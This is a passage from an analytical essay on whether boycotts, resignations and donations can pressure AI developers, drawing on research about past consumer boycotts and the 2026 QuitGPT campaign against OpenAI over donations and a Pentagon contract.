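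In the worked example, suppose 5% of sincere employees who warn about AI would give up their shares to speak, but only 0.1% of insincere ones would. Seeing an employee give up her shares would raise the observer's estimate that she is sincere from 30% to 96%. Seeing her keep them would lower it only to 29%, because almost nobody gives them up. Such a rare act can therefore be very convincing while barely reducing the credibility of warners who don't do it.

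Employees who resign avoid some of the problems with abstention. Journalists can confirm that they have left. Few people will suspect them of disliking technology, since they chose to build it. They also know recent models well, at least for a while after they leave. Resignation is a less clear signal when the employee leaves to start or join another AI company, because that may be a good career move.

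Most people who worry about AI have no job at a developer to give up. They could make another visible sacrifice, such as publicly giving a tenth of their income to AI safety groups. A donation is easier to verify than abstention, and the donor can keep using the models and learning about them. Nobody has tested whether donating would make the donor's warnings more believable, but the experiment with the overheard organiser suggests that it could, if it convinced people that the donor believed what she said.

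## What organised consumer boycotts have achieved

In a boycott, many customers stop buying from a company and say what would bring them back, so the company can end the pressure by meeting their demands. A boycott also gives journalists a story, and research on other industries suggests that the coverage matters more than the lost sales.

*A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) examined boycotts that major American newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Companies gave in more often when a boycott received a lot of media attention, especially if their reputation had recently declined. *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) cited this study among several that put the success rate of prominent boycotts at a quarter or more. The 2011 paper's data covered 133 boycotts of 177 companies, and about 25% of the boycotts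 won a concession, according to the Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011).

That rate applies only to boycotts that national newspapers reported. If, for every boycott in the sample, nine others failed without being reported, the true success rate would be 2.5%. Many of the concessions were also small. In 2001 Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition boycotted Toyota over an advertisement that it considered racist. Toyota withdrew the advertisement and said it would raise its minority-spending budget by 35%, but it did not have to give up its main business.

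Some companies protect their image without conceding anything. When a Christian group boycotted Burger King in 1990 for sponsoring television shows it disliked, the company bought newspaper advertisements declaring its support for traditional values. McDonnell and King call such statements, which avoid the subject of the complaint, prosocial claims.

King told Northwestern University's Institute for Policy Research, in *Do Boycotts Work?*, that the typical boycott has little effect on sales, because people keep buying out of habit and many boycotters were never customers. But share prices fell in his 2011 study, by an average of 0.5% after a boycott was announced and by 0.7% for each day of national coverage. Companies with plenty of spare resources were better protected, which suggests that a boycott would do less harm to a developer with over $100 billion in hand.

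Media attention may not cause all the concessions that go with it, because journalists may write more about a boycott when the company already looks likely to give in. Still, the number of people involved seems to matter less than media attention. BYU News reports that King and Sarah Soule, in an earlier study of protests over 28 years, found that larger protests did not lower share prices more than small ones, and that boycotts did no better than other kinds of protest.

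### Goya and Spotify

In July 2020 the chief executive of Goya, a Latin food brand, praised President Trump. Trump's critics called for a boycott of the brand, and his supporters responded with a "buycott", a campaign to buy more. Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu (2022), in *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism*, found that the boycott dominated social media and news coverage, but shopping records showed that Goya's sales rose by 22%. The increase disappeared within three weeks.

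Goya's sales rose by 56.4% in heavily Republican counties during the boycott. The researchers found no strong boycott effect in heavily Democratic counties or among Latino customers, who were Goya's main buyers. SciTechDaily, however, reports a modest effect in the Democratic counties that lasted up to eight weeks. Anyone who judged the boycott by online posts would have been wrong about whether sales rose or fell.

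The same researchers examined Spotify in their *Rejoinder* (2022) to commentators. Spotify is a closer comparison for AI companies because it also sells subscriptions. In January 2022 the musician Neil Young removed his songs to protest COVID-19 misinformation on a podcast that Spotify carried, and many people called for a boycott. Card payments from a panel of 1.56 million Americans showed that Spotify's subscribers and revenue kept growing at their earlier rate over the next eight weeks. The online calls to leave died out within two weeks.

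Spotify's shares fell 12% around the time of the boycott. Much of the press blamed the controversy, but some analysts blamed missed financial targets. Liaukonytė and her colleagues suggest that subscribers stayed partly because they would have lost their personalised playlists. Someone whose chatbot remembers months of conversations has a similar reason to stay with it.

### Aerosol sprays after 1974

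American consumers once turned away from aerosol cans, a popular product, because scientists had warned of a future danger. In 1974 the chemists F. Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina reported that fluorocarbons, the propellant gases in most of these cans, could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Their prediction rested almost entirely on laboratory work and computer projections, and two years later nobody had measured any loss of ozone.

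World use of fluorocarbons had been growing by about 10% a year, but it fell by about 15% between 1974 and 1975. Resources, a policy magazine of the time, attributed the fall to bad publicity. The entire fall took place in the United States, which accounted for about half of world use, so American use must have fallen by roughly 30% in a year. The recession there may explain part of this, but Europe and Japan also had recessions, and their use did not fall.

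On 17 June 1975 Sam Johnson, the head of SC Johnson, announced that his company had stopped using CFCs. It was then the country's fifth-largest maker of aerosol sprays, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. In *Taking CFCs Out of Aerosols*, SC Johnson presents the decision as a matter of conscience and says that one executive wanted to wait for more research. Johnson may well have been sincere, but his customers were also becoming nervous about his products.

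Fluorocarbon emissions from American aerosols fell from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, according to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15 [1978]* (1978). This 41% fall came before the federal ban began.

Consumers can't take credit for all of the decline, because manufacturers could see the ban coming. Federal agencies proposed one in October 1976, so the 1977 figure partly reflects companies preparing for it. Even before that, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had petitioned for a ban on the sprays (Environmental Law Reporter, 1975), and Oregon had passed its own ban in June 1975. The best evidence of consumers' influence is therefore the decline between 1974 and 1975, when a federal ban was still uncertain.

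Consumers gave up very little. They could buy a pump spray or a can with a different propellant, and the EPA thought they might not notice any difference. Switching was almost as easy for manufacturers, who could remove the dangerous ingredient, fluorocarbons, and go on selling deodorant. Hydrocarbon gases cost less and worked in much the same way, although they caught fire easily.

An AI developer can't do the same, because the ability that worries people is often the one customers pay for. An agent that can write complex software without supervision can also find ways to break into other people's computers. Developers are more like DuPont, which made the gas and stood to lose sales, than SC Johnson, which only bought it and could change suppliers.

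A partial boycott of aerosols also achieved more than a partial boycott of AI might. Each unsold can kept some gas out of the atmosphere, so a 30% fall in use cut new aerosol pollution by about 30%. If 30% of customers gave up AI, developers might still have enough money to train the next model.

### What QuitGPT wanted

QuitGPT, the largest boycott of an AI developer so far, was driven by political objections far more than by fear of extinction. It began in early February 2026, after campaign finance filings revealed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump. Geo News' *'QuitGPT' explained* (2026) reports that the organisers also objected to Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which carries out deportations, using an OpenAI model to screen job applicants' résumés.

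QuitGPT's early website listed further complaints, including users' emotional dependence on chatbots, advertising, environmental damage from data centres and OpenAI's retreat from its charitable mission. When OpenAI agreed at the end of February to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks, the organisers made that deal a main target too.

In the interview *Raving Against the Machine*, the organisers said the boycott would end if OpenAI's executives stopped giving money to Trump and to the technology industry's super PACs, and if the company refused to let anyone use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. They added that they are "not an anti-AI movement". OpenAI could meet all these demands without slowing the training of its next model.

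### How many people took part

By mid-February, more than 17,000 people had signed a pledge saying they had cancelled their ChatGPT subscription or intended to, according to the organisers' figures in TechRadar's *QuitGPT*. By 2 March the campaign claimed 1.5 million participants, but this total also included people who had shared a message on social media or registered on the campaign's website, according to Roya News' *Campaign Urges Boycott of ChatGPT After Controversial Deal* (2026). FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* reports a later claim of 2.5 million, based on a similarly broad definition.

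The organisers eventually claimed 4.5 million participants but estimated that they had caused only about 200,000 cancellations, or one for every 22 participants. Nobody has independently verified either number. At $20 a month, 200,000 subscriptions are worth $48 million a year, about 0.1% of the $50 billion in annualised revenue that OpenAI had by the autumn. The organisers also claimed to have reduced OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion, which must be an estimate because OpenAI's shares did not trade publicly.

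Independent data from Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use, show that American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295% on Saturday 28 February compared with the day before. If 20,000 people had deleted the app on Friday, that would mean 79,000 on Saturday, but without Friday's actual number, nobody can tell how many users left. Ekpotu (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*, writes that OpenAI lost millions of loyal customers that weekend, but a percentage can't show that. People can also delete the app and keep using the website, or forget to cancel their subscription.

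IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* compares the 295% rise in uninstalls with an "average daily churn" of 9%. The 9% is probably the usual change in the number of uninstalls from one day to the next, because if 9% of users deleted the app each day, over 90% would be gone within a month. A rise of 295% is still exceptional by that measure. New downloads changed much less, falling by 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday.

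ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in early March and more than 1.2 billion by September. It gained roughly 1.6 million users a day on average, which means it added more users every three days than QuitGPT ever claimed as participants. ChatGPT might have grown faster without the boycott, but any lasting loss was too small to stop its growth.

### Why OpenAI amended its Pentagon contract

On Monday 2 March, three days after announcing OpenAI's Pentagon deal, Altman said that the company would amend it. He admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", according to Capacity's *OpenAI CEO updates ‘opportunistic and sloppy’ Pentagon AI deal* (2026). QuitGPT's organisers count the amendment among their achievements. The timing is consistent with their claim, since the surge in uninstalls came two days before Altman's statement.

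The dispute began when the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes" and Amodei refused because this could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On Friday 27 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and OpenAI announced its own deal hours later.

OpenAI's employees had started to apply pressure before the deal existed. On 26 February, employees of Google and OpenAI published a joint letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking both companies' leaders to refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Soon afterwards it had over 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. Perhaps 50 or 60 came from OpenAI, but 50 AI researchers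 are much harder to replace than 50 subscribers. By 10 March the total was nearly 900, according to Fortune (2026), and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, had resigned over the deal.

Altman may also have needed little persuading. On the day of the deal, he had already said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits (Axios, *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*, 2026). OpenAI's first statement about the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance. Critics doubted that the contract's wording guaranteed this, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) attributes the amendment to a widespread backlash over the risk of such surveillance.

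According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the new text of the contract rules out domestic surveillance that relies on commercially purchased personal data, and intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. These terms suggest that people who had studied the contract influenced it more than people who deleted ChatGPT, since uninstalling the app shows anger but doesn't identify which clauses the contract needs.

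Engadget's *OpenAI will amend Defense Department deal to prevent mass surveillance* reports that Altman first gave the new wording to his staff in an internal post, which he then published, so he was at least partly trying to reassure employees. The boycott probably made the matter more urgent, but the employees' letter, the critics and Altman's own earlier position could together explain the amendment without it. Internal messages from that weekend would settle whether the boycott contributed if they mentioned the uninstalls, or showed that managers had decided to amend the contract before the uninstall figures came in.

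OpenAI gave up little. It kept the contract, and the new text only bars people from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance. RANE (2026), a risk analysis company, noted that Altman announced no change on lethal autonomous weapons, the other issue in dispute. The Intercept (2026) thought OpenAI's confused explanations had raised more doubts about how far the company would go along with the government.

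The amendment did not address the boycott's original demand, which was about political donations. Brockman later backed out of a donation to the industry's super PACs, but only after OpenAI's employees objected. The boycott may have influenced them, since employees may find it easier to complain about a donation when they see that the public is angry about it. If so, the boycott affected the company through its staff rather than its revenue.

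### Customers who moved to Claude

QuitGPT's organisers told people to switch to another chatbot, and many chose Anthropic's Claude. It became the most downloaded app in Apple's American store that Saturday, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*, though ChatGPT was still second.

Claude had been rising before the boycott took off. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Claude ranked 42nd in the App Store until Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements mocking OpenAI's plan to put advertising in ChatGPT, after which it stayed in the top ten. Claude's downloads rose by 37% on the Friday of the dispute. OpenAI announced its deal only late that day, so much of this rise probably came from publicity about Anthropic's refusal. Anthropic then released a tool for importing memories from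 rival chatbots, which removed an obstacle to switching similar to one that may have kept people on Spotify.

A boycott hurts a company more when customers switch to a rival than when they only cancel, if the company cares about its position against that rival. When someone cancels a $20-a-month ChatGPT subscription and buys nothing else, OpenAI loses $240 a year relative to Anthropic. If they move to Claude instead, OpenAI loses $480 a year relative to Anthropic, because Anthropic also gains $240, but the industry's total revenue stays the same.

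Consumers who switch products can reward a developer for a sacrifice, though probably not enough to cover its cost. Anthropic's lost Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, about what 830,000 people would pay in a year at $20 a month. If all 200,000 people who supposedly cancelled ChatGPT had bought Claude instead, their subscriptions would have replaced about a quarter of the contract's maximum value in a year. Anthropic also gained publicity, which may have helped it win business customers worth far more.

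Customers can only reward conduct they know about. On 24 February, four days before Claude reached first place, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. Someone worried about catastrophe could have seen that as a reason to leave. The people who moved to Claude that weekend were responding to Anthropic's position on surveillance and weapons, and most had probably never heard of the promise.

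### What a boycott to slow AI would need

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, has called for a boycott over catastrophic risk. He wants it to cover all generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and image generators, until companies can make it reliable and trustworthy. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, published on 9 September, Marcus (2026) doubts that AI will wipe out humanity but fears engineered diseases, wars and attacks on critical infrastructure. He answers the objection that China would carry on by saying that the United States should make a deal with China.

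This boycott's target suits someone who wants the whole field to slow down, since it leaves no rival developer to switch to. But the condition for ending it is vague. Marcus would lift it if the leading developers "get their house in order", which any of them could claim to have done already. By contrast, Toyota knew exactly which advertisement to withdraw. A boycott of AI would need a demand that outsiders could check as easily, such as that no developer release a new model until independent evaluators have tested it and published their findings.

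The demand must also cost the company less than the boycott would, or the company has no financial reason to agree. Suppose that delaying its next model by six months would cost OpenAI 10% of its annualised revenue, or $5 billion. For a boycott to cost as much, about 21 million subscribers, roughly a fifth of ChatGPT's paying users, would have to leave for a year. If the demand were instead for outside testing that cost OpenAI $50 million, only about 210,000 would have to leave, close to the number QuitGPT claims to have persuaded. Both costs are invented, but they suggest that a boycott has a much better chance of winning outside testing than of winning a delay.

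Organisers could reach the same sums with far fewer people by persuading institutions to cancel. According to the organisers, one QuitGPT supporter gathered 500 signatures urging the University of Edinburgh to cancel an AI contract worth over a million dollars a year. That contract is worth more than 4,000 individual subscriptions. A university also has meetings, minutes and a budget, so campaigners could check whether it had cancelled.

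People who boycott a product need a substitute, as deodorant buyers had in the pump spray. QuitGPT's organisers cite the historian Rutger Bregman's advice that the best boycotts are "narrow, and they are easy". Theirs was easy because Claude and Gemini could do most of what ChatGPT did. For a boycott of every leading developer, the closest substitute would be an older open model running on the customer's own computer, which would give no developer money to build the next model.

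Campaigners could instead offer to return to the first developer that accepts their demand. Each company would then have a reason to agree before its rivals did, and the ease of switching would help the campaigners. But a developer that slowed down would eventually have a weaker model than its rivals, and the tactic would work only if its new customers stayed anyway. QuitGPT provides no evidence that they would, because the people who moved to Claude did not have to accept a worse product.

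A boycott might achieve more by making a law easier to pass. By the time the American ban on fluorocarbon sprays took effect, many manufacturers had switched, so they had little reason to fight it and might have welcomed a rule that bound their slower competitors. If a boycott persuaded one or two developers to accept outside testing, they too would gain from a law that forced the others to do the same.

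*A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) reports that QuitGPT was still campaigning in June, when OpenAI was considering selling shares to the public. A public listing could give boycotters more influence, because the boycotts in King's studies mainly hurt share prices. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, researchers could run an event study of any boycott of the company.
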